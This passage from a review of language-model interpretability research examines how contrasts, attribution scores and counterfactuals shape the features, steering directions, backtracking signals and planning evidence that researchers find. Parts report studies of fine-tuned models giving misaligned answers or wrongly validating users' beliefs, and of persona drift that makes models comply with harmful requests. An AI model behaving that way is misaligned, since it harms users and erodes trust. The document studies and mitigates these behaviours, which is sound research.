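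They averaged the attribution over the prompt's tokens, subtracted the same quantity for the aligned answer, and averaged the difference over the pairs. They then shortlisted the 100 latents with the largest average differences.

Because both answers follow the same prompt, and a model that reads from left to right can't see what comes next, the prompt's activations are identical in the two cases. The difference in attribution therefore simplifies to

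−((gₜ − g′ₜ) · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

where g′ₜ is the gradient for the aligned answer. Only the gradients separate the two groups. A plain activation difference over the same tokens would give every latent a score of zero.

To compare the shortlists, Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered the models with each listed latent. They suppressed the latent in the misaligned model to see whether bad behaviour became rarer, and boosted it in the well-behaved model to see whether bad behaviour appeared. GPT-5 graded the answers. In both tests, more latents worked from the attribution list than from the activation list, and the attribution list's average effect was larger. They got the same result, this time using 148 pairs of answers, for a second model that sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

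One latent had the highest attribution difference in both cases. The tokens it promotes include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and the web passages that activate it most are heated political arguments. Steering with it made the text aggressive and often violent, so it was named the "provocative" latent. It also had the strongest steering effect of any latent on either list, increasing misaligned behaviour by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

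So changing the contrast doesn't always change the top factor. The two behaviours may share a mechanism, as the steering results suggest. But the two sets of pairs could also share an incidental difference. If the bad answers in both sets were more dramatic in tone than the good ones, a latent for dramatic tone would rank highly in both. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call the convergence surprising and say it needs further study.

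### Was it the groups or the score?

The newer ranking found better latents for steering, but it differs from the older one in both the groups it compares and the score it uses. Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested two of the four possible combinations of groups and score.

| Groups | Activation difference | Attribution difference |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned model against aligned model | Older ranking | Not tested |
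| Misaligned answers against aligned answers from one model | Not tested | Newer ranking |

Dupre la Tour and Mossing credit the score because attribution, unlike an activation difference, estimates a causal effect. That is plausible, but the groups being compared could matter too. Two answers to one prompt share the model and the topic, while two models can differ in everything that fine-tuning changed. The researchers themselves expect the older ranking to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, which teaches a model more diverse behaviours.

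The missing combinations look feasible. A researcher could compare activations on the answer tokens instead of the prompt tokens, or compute attributions for one fixed set of answers in both models.

Changing the score alone can make a large difference. In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) kept the contrast fixed and varied what they measured. They contrasted alternative words in the same context, such as "she" and "he", in tests of ten language models on 15 tasks. They built one set of directions from differences in activations and another from differences in gradients. The activation directions were best at detecting a concept, but the gradient directions were better at changing the model's behaviour. Using gradients roughly doubled the effect of steering, although most of this advantage disappeared when they did not choose the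 best layer.

This makes it more likely that the score caused at least part of OpenAI's improvement. The evidence isn't conclusive, because attribution multiplies a gradient by an activation, and Drechsel and Herbold constructed new directions instead of ranking existing latents by attribution.

### Five choices behind an attribution

Attribution in a language model involves further choices, because each token the model generates becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that a researcher should specify five things, whose initials spell SCOPE, before interpreting the scores.

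| Element | What the researcher specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The quantity to explain | The probability of a token |
| Conditioning | What stays fixed | The answer written so far |
| Output | The text to explain | One token or a whole sentence |
| Process | How the model generates text | One token at a time |
| Eligible features | What can receive credit | Only words in the prompt |

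Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If an explanation can credit any earlier token, most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict the next one. If it can credit only tokens in the prompt, most of the credit goes to "black".

Nguyen measured this effect on 120 factual questions, using the open model OLMoE and answers of up to 16 tokens. With Integrated Gradients and a baseline of zeros, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the credit and the question received 25%. The system prompt, which gives general instructions, got 10%, and the remaining 36% went to formatting tokens that carry no content.

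Nguyen calls it the self-attribution fallacy to conclude from these figures that the question mattered less than the model's own words. The fallacy could mislead a developer who wants to know why a summary contains an invented fact. If the summary's earlier words receive most of the attribution, the developer may rule out the source document and try to change how the model generates text. An attribution restricted to the document might instead identify the passage that caused the error.

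Nguyen then changed one element at a time and compared how the prompt's tokens ranked before and after. A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The logit is the model's raw score for a token, before that score is converted to a probability.

| Comparison | Rank correlation | Overlap of top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer tokens eligible or held fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |
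| Logit or log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit or probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability or probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Holding the earlier answer fixed changes the baseline. Nguyen gave the answer's tokens their real values in the baseline, so the comparison was with a blank prompt followed by the actual partial answer instead of an entirely blank input.

The lowest correlation is surprising because a token's log-probability rises whenever its probability does. At any one point, the two gradients rank the inputs identically, since the gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p. But Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. Using the probability gives more weight to the parts of the path where the token is likely, which can change how the inputs rank.

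Some of the disagreement may be numerical error. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its "expert" subnetworks, and the experts it uses can change abruptly along the path. The credits should add up to the change in the output, but their sum was typically off by 47% to 121%, depending on the number of steps in the calculation. Nguyen does not report how well two runs of the same setting agree when only the number of steps differs, so it is hard to say how much of the reordering comes from the new question. The rankings did contain real information, since removing tokens in order of credit affected the prediction more than removing them in random order for 91% of the answer tokens tested.

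A researcher can also put the contrast into the score itself. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues studied cases where a model chose a wrong token, and attributed the difference between that token's logit and the logit of a correct alternative. The cases came from benchmarks for instruction following, long tasks with tools, mathematics and programming. The result was informative in most cases, and the most common pattern was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant token, such as "commas" in an instruction about punctuation. On average, masking about two of the highest-ranked tokens was enough to reverse the model's preference. Many of the mathematical failures remained unexplained, perhaps because an error in reasoning doesn't always depend on one choice between two tokens.

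### When the examples differ in other ways

A difference-of-means direction includes every average difference between the two groups, whether the researcher intended it or not. Suppose a concept shifts the activations by one unit along direction u, and each additional token of text shifts them by 0.1 units along an unrelated direction w. If the positive examples average 40 tokens and the negative ones 10, then

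v = u + 0.1 × (40 − 10)w = u + 3w

The direction mostly measures length, and its cosine similarity with u is only 1/√10, or about 0.32, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Collecting more examples of the same kind reduces random noise but doesn't change the 3w term.

The same problem arises with topic. If all the refusals in a dataset are replies to dangerous requests, and all the helpful answers are replies to recipe requests, the resulting direction mixes refusal with the difference between dangerous topics and cooking.

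Leaving out the labels doesn't solve this problem, as Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 with methods that search for a model's "knowledge" without being told which answers are true. One such method takes two versions of each question, one for each possible answer, and looks for a direction that gives them opposite and confident values. When the researchers added irrelevant words to the two versions at random, the method could learn to distinguish the words instead of truth from falsehood, because either distinction satisfied its conditions.

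Later work has put more effort into constructing the examples. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, list length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and the framing of the task as differences that can contaminate a steering vector. To build a vector that replaces "treasury" with "bank", they ask a model to guess a word from each of two lists of clues. Both lists contain "money" and "finance", but one adds "teller" and "account" while the other adds "bonds" and "reserve". The shared clues keep the topic the same. Another language model writes 500 pairs of lists, and automatic filters discard about three quarters of them, including pairs in which the lists differ in length by more than two tokens.

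They also used word clues to steer behaviour, and compared the results with those from a vector based on the usual multiple-choice questions. A language model graded the steered answers from 0 to 2 for how clearly they showed the target behaviour. A good vector should produce high scores on relevant prompts and low scores on unrelated ones.

| Source of the vector | Refusal: harmful requests | Refusal: unrelated prompts | Honesty: leading claims | Honesty: unrelated prompts |
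|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 1.36 | 0.58 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Word clues | 1.66 | 0.28 | 1.54 | 0.30 |

The word clues produced a stronger and more selective effect, but it isn't certain that better matching was the reason. Multiple-choice pairs are usually closely matched already, since the two versions differ only in the answer chosen. The word-clue vector also averages three contrasts per behaviour. For example, refusing was contrasted with complying, explaining and role-playing.

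Prompt format can affect a direction even when the pairs are well matched. Some of Braun's seven prompt types already contained an answer such as "A" or "Yes", and others stopped just before it. Across 36 behaviours in Llama 2, vectors for the same behaviour from different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, and similar formats gave more similar vectors. Braun suggests that a model needs different computations to produce an answer than to continue after one.

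Their average effects were nevertheless similar, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one type of prompt tended to be easy to steer with the others. The agreement was much weaker for individual questions. Some pairs of vectors had negatively correlated effects, so a question that responded well to one tended to respond badly to the other. Two contrasts for the same behaviour can therefore look equivalent on average but affect different cases.

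Braun's data also suggest caution in using consistency as a test. When the prompts included explicit instructions to show or avoid a behaviour, as few as ten pairs gave almost the same vector as the full dataset, but these vectors did not steer better overall. The consistency may come partly from the wording of the instructions, which adds a similar difference to every pair.

### Choosing the negative examples

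Researchers often choose examples of a concept more carefully than they choose what to compare them with. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) tested the choice of comparison while looking for SAE latents that represent a particular language. They first found the latents that were active in nearly all of 100 sentences in one language, such as German. Most of these latents respond to general properties of text such as punctuation, so the researchers removed any that were also consistently active on sequences of random tokens. Usually fewer than five latents remained.

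Most of the steering effect came from filtering the latents with the negative set. When Wong and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with unfiltered latents, the model wrote in the desired language about 18 times less often.

They also replaced the random tokens with sentences from other languages or with English sentences alone. The table shows how well the resulting vectors made three models translate into 12 languages. Each score combines the share of outputs in the correct language with BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

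| Model | Random tokens | Other languages | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 16.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 9.8 | 10.3 | 10.8 |

Most of the differences are small. The exception is Gemma 3 4B with English as the negative set, where the share of outputs in the correct language fell from 68.8% to 54.6%. Wong and colleagues suggest that an English negative set may remove latents that closely related languages share with English. They compare the translations but do not report which latents passed each filter, so the top latent may have changed even where the score barely changed.

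Comparing German with random tokens could also find latents for coherent language in general. Wong and colleagues note that AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used a similar contrast, between sentences and strings of non-words, for that purpose. A further test ruled out this possibility for most languages. In Llama, the top latents for Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese were strongly active on their own language and almost inactive on the other languages tested. The exception was English, whose top latent was barely active even on English text.

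When there are several classes, the researcher can compare one class with another (a pairwise contrast) or with all the others together (a one-sided contrast). For difference-of-means directions, the two are closely related. If μₖ is the average activation of class k among K classes of equal weight, the one-sided direction is

μₖ − average of the other means = average of the K − 1 pairwise directions from the others to k

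Suppose the averages for English, French and German are (0, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1). French minus English is (2, 1), so the first coordinate differs most. French minus German is (0, 2), so only the second coordinate differs. French minus the average of the other two is (1, 1.5), so both coordinates differ, the second more than the first. A researcher therefore gets three different answers about what is distinctive about French.

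Wang and colleagues found this kind of variation in a real model. They built five vectors toward "bank", each from a different alternative, such as "treasury", "lender" or "brokerage". The cosine similarity between these vectors was only about 0.3 to 0.4. The "treasury" vector worked well when the model would otherwise have written "treasury", but not when it would have written "lender". Averaging the five gave a more general vector, which also had some effect on related words they hadn't used to build it.

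One-sided contrasts also scale better, since ten classes require ten directions instead of 45 pairwise ones. Drechsel and Herbold found that one-sided and pairwise contrasts generally performed about equally well on the same tasks, except in methods that train a small encoder and decoder. Two of these methods detected concepts better with one-sided contrasts, and one steered less effectively. However, Braun's results show that similar performance doesn't imply similar directions.

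### Counterfactual prompts in activation patching

Researchers often use activation patching to find which parts of a network carry out a task. They run the model on one prompt and save its activations, then run it on an altered, or counterfactual, prompt that leads to a different answer. They then copy a single component's activation from the original run into the altered one and measure how much this restores the original answer. The components that matter most and their connections make up a circuit.

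The counterfactual prompt determines which components the circuit can contain. Suppose one component of a model stores the country in a prompt and another stores the type of fact requested. The original prompt is "The capital of France is". If the counterfactual is "The capital of Italy is", restoring the country brings back "Paris", while restoring the type of fact does nothing because it never changed. If the counterfactual is "The currency of France is", the results are reversed. The model needs both components to complete the original prompt, but each experiment finds only one.

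*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends a counterfactual that removes the relevant information while keeping the rest of the prompt as similar as possible. This makes the result easier to interpret, but a closer match also means that more of the necessary components behave the same way on both prompts, and patching can't detect those components.

The benchmark *MIB* (2025) notes that the counterfactual largely defines the task, so it assigns fixed counterfactuals to each example. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that also used fixed counterfactuals. This makes comparisons between methods fair, but the scores can't show how much a circuit would change with a different counterfactual.

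Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, looked for circuits in protein language models, which process sequences of amino acids instead of words. They hid one amino acid in a segment that occurs twice in a protein, so that the model could fill the gap by consulting the other copy. For the counterfactual, they replaced every amino acid in that other copy with the one that evolution most readily substitutes for it. Then they ranked the components by importance and added them to the circuit until it kept at least 85% of the model's performance, defined as

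(circuit's score − counterfactual score) / (full model's score − counterfactual score)

Each score is the average log-probability of the correct amino acid, and components outside the circuit take their values from the counterfactual. The choice of counterfactual therefore affects both the ranking of the components and the test for whether the circuit is large enough.

The circuit also depended on the examples. It needed about 14% of the model's components when the two copies were identical and about 17% when they differed by mutations. The larger circuit contained most of the smaller one and also worked on identical copies, but the smaller one did not fully restore the model's performance on mutated copies. A researcher who tested only identical copies would have missed part of the mechanism. Circuits also vary from one sample of data to the next, so Pomerants and colleagues interpreted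 only the attention heads (components that move information between positions) that appeared consistently, which were 149 of 1,152 in their main model.

Using several counterfactuals can make an explanation more precise. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes copying activations from a prompt that follows the same rule as the original but contains different tokens. Any benefit that remains must come from information that doesn't depend on the particular tokens. The researchers also patch randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit to check whether any group of heads would produce the same effect.

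*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) extends the choice of contrast from pairs of answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", to any change of prompt. It adds instructions such as "Answer with joy" or "Answer with anger" and looks for heads whose outputs align with the resulting directions. Researchers can use this method to study circuits for tone or persona, but the problem of unmatched examples returns, since a head might respond to the wording of the instruction rather than the emotion.

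### Concepts without labels

Given these difficulties with contrasts, researchers might prefer to discover concepts without them. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues argue that labels and contrasting prompts favour simple concepts that people already know how to annotate, such as tense or language, but a model's behaviour may depend on something that nobody thought to label.

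In one example, a model reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters. For middle-income occupations, such as accounting, it is more likely to answer yes if the person is a man. Its probability of answering yes therefore falls into four ranges, or behaviour classes, which depend on occupation and gender.

The method receives the model's activations and the behaviour classes, but no labels for occupation or gender. It is trained to compress each activation vector into a few numbers that meet two conditions. The numbers must predict the behaviour class, and for any two classes, some examples must differ in only one number. The second condition reflects the assumption that changing one concept can be enough to change the behaviour. Goyal and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true concepts, apart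 from their order and scale, if this assumption and another about how concepts determine behaviour both hold.

The method was tested on real biographies with simulated behaviour, so the true factors were known. With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the recovered numbers had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true factors. The correlation was 0.54 without the condition about single changes, and 0.51 for SAE latents. The SAEs contained most of the relevant information, but it was spread over many latents, so selecting the two that best predicted the behaviour lost much of it.

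Goyal and colleagues also applied the method to Llama's refusals. They sorted harmful, harmless and seemingly harmful prompts into three classes by the model's probability of refusing. The method found two dimensions, which they interpret as harmfulness and topic. Nobody knows the true concepts, so they based this interpretation on how the three kinds of prompt are arranged in a plot.

The method still depends on a contrast between behaviour classes, which an expert defines or an algorithm creates by clustering the model's output probabilities. If the expert in the salary example merged the two classes for medium incomes, gender would no longer distinguish any class from another. The method would then have no basis for finding gender, even though the model would still treat men and women differently. A question about something other than salary would lead to different classes and could reveal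 different concepts.

Choosing behaviours is still easier than choosing concepts, because a researcher can observe what a model does without knowing why. Someone who doesn't suspect gender bias would probably never contrast men with women, but could notice that the model's answers for medium-income occupations fall into two groups.

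## Signals that come before a language model changes course

A language model writes one token at a time, so its activations form a time series, as the positions of a molecule do. The model may follow one line of reasoning for many sentences and then drop it. As with a physical system, researchers can look for signals of the current state and signals of a coming switch, counting in tokens how far ahead they predict.

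*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes two signals that came before a model corrected itself. Steering pushed Llama 3.3 70B off topic, but the model sometimes interrupted itself with words such as "Wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. In 146 of these episodes, one set of latents was active throughout the off-topic stretch and began to decline as the correction approached. Another set, the backtracking latents, stayed low until shortly before the correction, then rose and peaked just after it started.

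The first set mainly marks the off-topic state, and the second looks more like a signal of the coming switch. But the researchers found the backtracking latents by searching for terms such as "apologize" and "mistake", so these latents may partly track the wording of the correction. Every episode also ended in a correction, so the averages can't show how often the same latents rise without one.

### Steering with the moments before backtracking

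Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and they often backtrack, which means that they abandon one approach and try another. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training on reasoning. They collected its working on 300 prompts and had GPT-4o mark the sentences that backtrack. Then they computed difference-of-means directions at various distances from those sentences:

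v = (average activation at positions linked to backtracking) − (average activation at all the chosen positions)

The second average includes the first group, but this changes only the length of v. If a fraction q of the positions belongs to the backtracking group, with mean m₁, and the rest have mean m₀, then

v = m₁ − (q·m₁ + (1 − q)·m₀) = (1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)

which points the same way as an ordinary difference of means.

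The directions that steered best came from activations 13 to 8 tokens before a backtracking event, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. They produced more backtracking than directions taken at the event itself. Ward and colleagues conclude that the earlier activations capture something that leads to backtracking.

They also ran the original Llama model on the same texts and computed the direction from its activations. Llama doesn't backtrack, even with steering, but steering the reasoning model with Llama's direction made it backtrack about as effectively as steering it with its own. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. So the extra training seems to have given a new use to a direction that already existed in Llama.

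Ward and colleagues tested whether the direction simply makes the model write "wait" by multiplying it by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores for each possible next token. The direction from the original model, taken at layer 10 of 32, did not noticeably raise the scores of "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers did raise the scores of such words, but they steered less well.

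The measure of success, the share of output words that were "wait" or "hmm", was cruder than the direction. Adding random noise to the activations also increased this share, though much less than the backtracking direction did. Without steering, GPT-4o agreed that 63% of the sentences flagged by these words were backtracking. At the highest steering strength tested, it agreed for only 48%. The researchers themselves judged the figure to be about 83%, but some of the extra "waits" under strong steering probably involve no change of course.

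### Why a cause can be a poor detector

The direction that steers well is bad at detecting backtracking. Ward and colleagues found the direction in much of the model's ordinary reasoning, and some backtracking occurred without it. They suspect it is one of several signals the model combines.

A factor can help cause backtracking without reliably predicting it. Suppose five independent factors each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model backtracks when their sum exceeds 4.59. This happens in 2% of sentences, close to the rate in the study. Adding 4 to one of the factors in every sentence raises the rate to 40%, so that factor is a cause. But when the factor is naturally at 2, well above its average, the model backtracks only 10% of the time, because the other four are usually too low. In about 12% of the sentences that do backtrack, the factor is below its average.

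The factor's d in a transition contrast is about 1.2, so it would rank well but still be useless as an alarm. The example also fits the study's observation that moderate steering worked and weak steering did not. In the example, adding 1 instead of 4 raises the rate only from 2% to 5%.

A signal can also predict an outcome without the model using it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to predict the word that would end the second line. In the largest models from three families, the probe did well at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, but much worse at later positions. On ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

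Ma and Rui replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this produced the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, it had almost no effect, but replacing the activation at the first line's last word did have an effect. These two models evidently still use the original rhyme word. The line break may contain information about the rhyme only because attention heads gather information from earlier words, whether or not later computation uses it.

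Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, measure a related difference for individual neurons. Besides recording how active a neuron is, they calculate its share of the change that its layer makes to the model's activations:

share = (neuron's contribution · layer's total change) / ‖layer's total change‖²

Suppose three neurons contribute (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, −3), which add up to (4, 0). Their shares, measured along the direction of that total, are 12/16, 4/16 and 0. The third neuron may be very active, but its share is 0 because its output is at right angles to the total. A contrast based on activations could still rank it first. Even a high share doesn't prove that a neuron influences behaviour, since later layers may be unaffected by the change.

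### Latents active just before "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, examined the same reasoning model but looked at the very last token before "wait". They used a crosscoder, which resembles an SAE but learns one list of latents for two models at once, here the reasoning model and its original version. For each of the 32,768 latents, they estimated

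contribution = probability of "wait" − probability of "wait" with the latent set to zero

and averaged the result over 620 pieces of reasoning, each cut off just before its first "wait". All these pieces come from the same kind of moment. The comparison is therefore between a latent's actual value and zero, and a latent that promotes "wait" could score highly even if it is equally active elsewhere.

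Troitskii and colleagues kept the 50 latents that most raised the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it. Strengthening the top latents often made the model repeat "wait" many times, while reversing them made the word disappear. They guess that these latents contribute directly to the word and may not control a particular way of reasoning. With a horizon of one token, the ranking seems to have picked up the start of the event itself, as in a double well when the particle has already begun to climb.

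The bottom-ranked latents produced more varied behaviour. On a problem about finding three primes that add up to 100, steering with them made the model return to its first approach, express uncertainty, recall irrelevant facts or finish its answer. Strengthening some latents made the model conclude, while reversing them led it to make further attempts. This makes sense if "wait" competes with other ways to continue, such as starting over or stopping. A researcher who kept only the top-ranked latents would have missed most of these behaviours.

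These examples all come from one prompt. In a broader test, the researchers steered with four latents on 100 mathematics problems, of which the model had originally solved 81. With each of the three bottom latents, it solved 79 to 84, a difference small enough to be chance. With the top latent, it solved 61. All four lengthened the answers, by a median of 21% to 45%.

The contrast with Ward and colleagues' result may not be due to distance alone. A direction from 8 to 13 tokens back doesn't encode "wait", while the top latents from one token back do, but the studies also used different layers, kinds of factor and scores. Both examined only this one reasoning model. To isolate the effect of distance, someone would have to apply one method at several distances.

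### One word, several events

Studies of backtracking often use "wait" as a label, but the word can mark different kinds of events. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, cut off a model's reasoning at many points, made it answer immediately each time, and recorded the probability of the correct answer. This probability often jumped. They placed the jump where the average of the next four measurements most exceeded the average of the previous four.

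Before the jump, "wait" typically introduced a new idea or a revision, as in "Wait, but actually", a use Hwang and colleagues call "rethink". After the jump, the model had usually found the answer and was checking it, which they call "recall". The method needs the correct answer and the complete reasoning, so it can't classify a "wait" as it appears. It also identifies a largest rise in any sequence, even if the increase is gradual, although the researchers report that sharp jumps consistently occur when the model reaches the right answer.

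Mixing the two uses of "wait" can hide a factor completely. Suppose a factor for confidence is 1 standard deviation below normal before a rethink "wait" and 1.5 above normal before a recall "wait". If 60% of the "waits" are rethinks, the average difference from normal is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0, so Cohen's d is zero even though the factor differs clearly from normal before both kinds. Troitskii and colleagues probably reduce this problem by using the first "wait" in each text, since early "waits" are more likely to be rethinks.

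The same word can also mean different things in different models. Hwang and colleagues compared a model trained on about 800,000 reasoning examples with one trained on about 1,000. The model trained on fewer examples used roughly 1.5 times as many rethink "waits", but a rethink "wait" in the other model was about four times as likely to come before a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the correct answer. Training on a few examples seems to teach a model to write "wait" more readily than it teaches the model when a new attempt is worthwhile.

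"Wait" is also more common when the model goes on to answer incorrectly. In the model with more training, the word's average probability at the start of a paragraph was 26% in reasoning that led to a wrong answer and 15% in reasoning that led to a right one. The model probably writes "wait" more often when its reasoning is already going wrong, rather than making mistakes because of the word. When the researchers suppressed "wait" along with other words typical of failed reasoning, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3%.

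In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) examined 6,000 attempts by Qwen3-8B at problems from a mathematics competition. Isolated early corrections were often compatible with a right answer, while failed attempts more often had serious backtracking that continued and clustered late. They used this pattern to decide when to stop an attempt, relying only on the text written so far. A useful warning must also rely only on that text, though researchers can use the rest of the attempt to check it.

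Backtracking can also be identified without a keyword. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason in their activations without writing the steps out. It counts a change as backtracking when one answer leads for at least three consecutive steps, another later leads for at least three, and the model gives the second as its final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. In 72% of these changes, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. The definition doesn't count the word "wait" on its own, but it also excludes cases where a model reconsiders and keeps its answer.

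Ideally, a researcher would also know whether a change of course was necessary. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) describes small models trained from scratch on search problems in which every dead end is known. A model can continue from a dead end or turn back when it doesn't need to, so the researchers can study a signal for being at a dead end (a state) separately from a signal for turning back (a switch).

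### Drifting away from the assistant

A chatbot's personality can change over a conversation, usually more gradually than its reasoning. Lu and colleagues tracked this drift with their Assistant Axis, the direction that separates a model's ordinary persona from the characters it can play. They had other language models play the users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. The three models they tested stayed close to their usual persona when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI.

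To find out what drives the movement, Lu and colleagues converted each user message into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They used these numbers to predict the model's position on the axis in its next reply and the change in position since its previous reply. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position but only 10% of the variance in the change. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on its previous position.

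The second figure may seem to suggest that changes are mostly unpredictable, but a low value is what one would expect if users tend to stay on one subject. Let V be the share of the variance in position that the latest message explains, and let ρ be the correlation between the positions that two successive messages predict. If the rest of the variation is independent from turn to turn, the latest message explains

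V(1 − ρ)² / (2V(1 − ρ) + 2(1 − V))

of the variance in the change. With V = 0.65, this is 33% if successive messages are unrelated and 10% if ρ is 0.55. A change depends on the difference between two messages, and the analysis used only one of them. Adding the previous message, or the model's previous position, might predict the change much better, but the researchers do not report such a test.

The same distinction affects Lu and colleagues' list of messages that "cause" drift, which includes demands that the model reflect on its own nature, emotional disclosures and requests for a particular literary voice. They found these types by looking for messages followed by a low position on the axis, so some may have come when the model was already far from its usual persona and only kept it there.

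A model's position on the axis does help predict what it will do later. In another experiment, the model answered a harmless question while playing one of 275 roles, then received a harmful request. The further its first answer was from the usual persona, the more often it went along with the request, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The axis came from comparing states, so a factor found that way can also help predict later behavior. The prediction is imprecise, because the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the usual persona, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The role instructions also remained in the conversation, so they could have caused both the position and the harmful answers.

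Lu and colleagues reduced harmful responses without having to predict the change. They set a minimum position on the axis and moved the activations back whenever they fell below it. This cut harmful responses to prompts designed to exploit personas by nearly 60%, without lowering performance on the ability tests they used.

### The end of a line

A line break is a much simpler change of course, and the right moment for it is known. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not the page layout, so it has to count the characters in the line, infer the maximum from earlier lines and determine whether the next word will fit.

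In one pair of examples, lines are limited to 50 characters and the current line has 42. If the next word is "tin", it fits, bringing the line to 46. If it is "aluminum", the line would reach 51, so the model should start a new one. Latents called boundary detectors are active in both cases because the line is near its limit. Latents called break predictors are active only when the next word is too long. Comparing these two cases therefore flags the break predictors but not the boundary detectors, which a researcher would find by comparing a line near the limit with one far from it.

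| Comparison | Boundary detector | Break predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Near the edge or far from it, with a next word that fits | Differs | Inactive in both |
| Near the edge, with a next word that fits or one that doesn't | Active in both | Differs |

The boundary detector marks a state, being near the edge of the line. Since lines near the edge usually end soon, it would also predict quite well whether a break comes within the next several words. But it can't show whether the break comes before or after the next word. The break predictor can, because it combines the remaining space with the word the model is about to write.

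Gurnee and colleagues also found break suppressors, which are active when the next word only just fits. Like the latents that suppress "wait", they show that a model can have separate signals for not switching. When the researchers replaced the model's internal estimate of the remaining space with an estimate for a different amount, the probability of a line break changed accordingly, so the estimate also has a causal role.

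### When a signal counts as a plan

The break predictor depends on a word the model has not yet written. Researchers count such a signal as planning only if it meets stricter conditions, because future text can be predictable for trivial reasons. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the coming numbers, even though the model needs no plan to produce them.

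One definition of planning has two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. The second, backward planning, is that the representation also causes the model to write a suitable context first. Given the prompt "The capital of Texas", a representation of "Austin" may cause the model to write "Austin" after "is". But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so this example doesn't meet the second condition.

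After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" only if it is going to write "accountant" next. Hanna and Ameisen examined the internals of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and only the largest chose "an" reliably. When they switched off the latents for the planned word, the correct "an" became less likely. This had almost no effect on sentences that required "a", which is the more common article and apparently the model's default. In rhyming couplets, the models often represented the rhyme in advance but did little to prepare the rest of the line for it.

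*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar idea into two tests for SAE latents, future-token encoding and precursor influence. A latent passes the first if its direction strongly promotes a token that the model will write later. It passes the second if subtracting that direction at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token in between and removes the future token from the output. A latent that passes both tests counts as evidence of planning. If a latent promotes the future token but matters only just before the model writes it, the paper calls this improvisation.

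In one programming task, Gemma 2 2B had to sort pairs of values by their second element, which requires a "1" near the end of the line. Latents for "1" were already influencing the model when it wrote a comma several tokens earlier. When those latents were suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed. Of 60 tasks that the model could solve, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The unclear cases included tasks where the future token also appeared in the prompt and tasks where steering reduced the output to nonsense. The nonsense cases are unclear because strong enough steering can remove any word from a text, whether or not the model had planned it.

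The version of the model without instruction training solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. This suggests that the training improved planning, but the samples are small, and the trained model scored perfectly only because the researchers selected tasks it could solve.

These tests apply to plans for a particular word. Ward and colleagues' direction would probably fail the first test because it doesn't promote "wait", but steering with it clearly changes what the model writes next. A signal can therefore precede and influence a change of course without representing any word the model will write.

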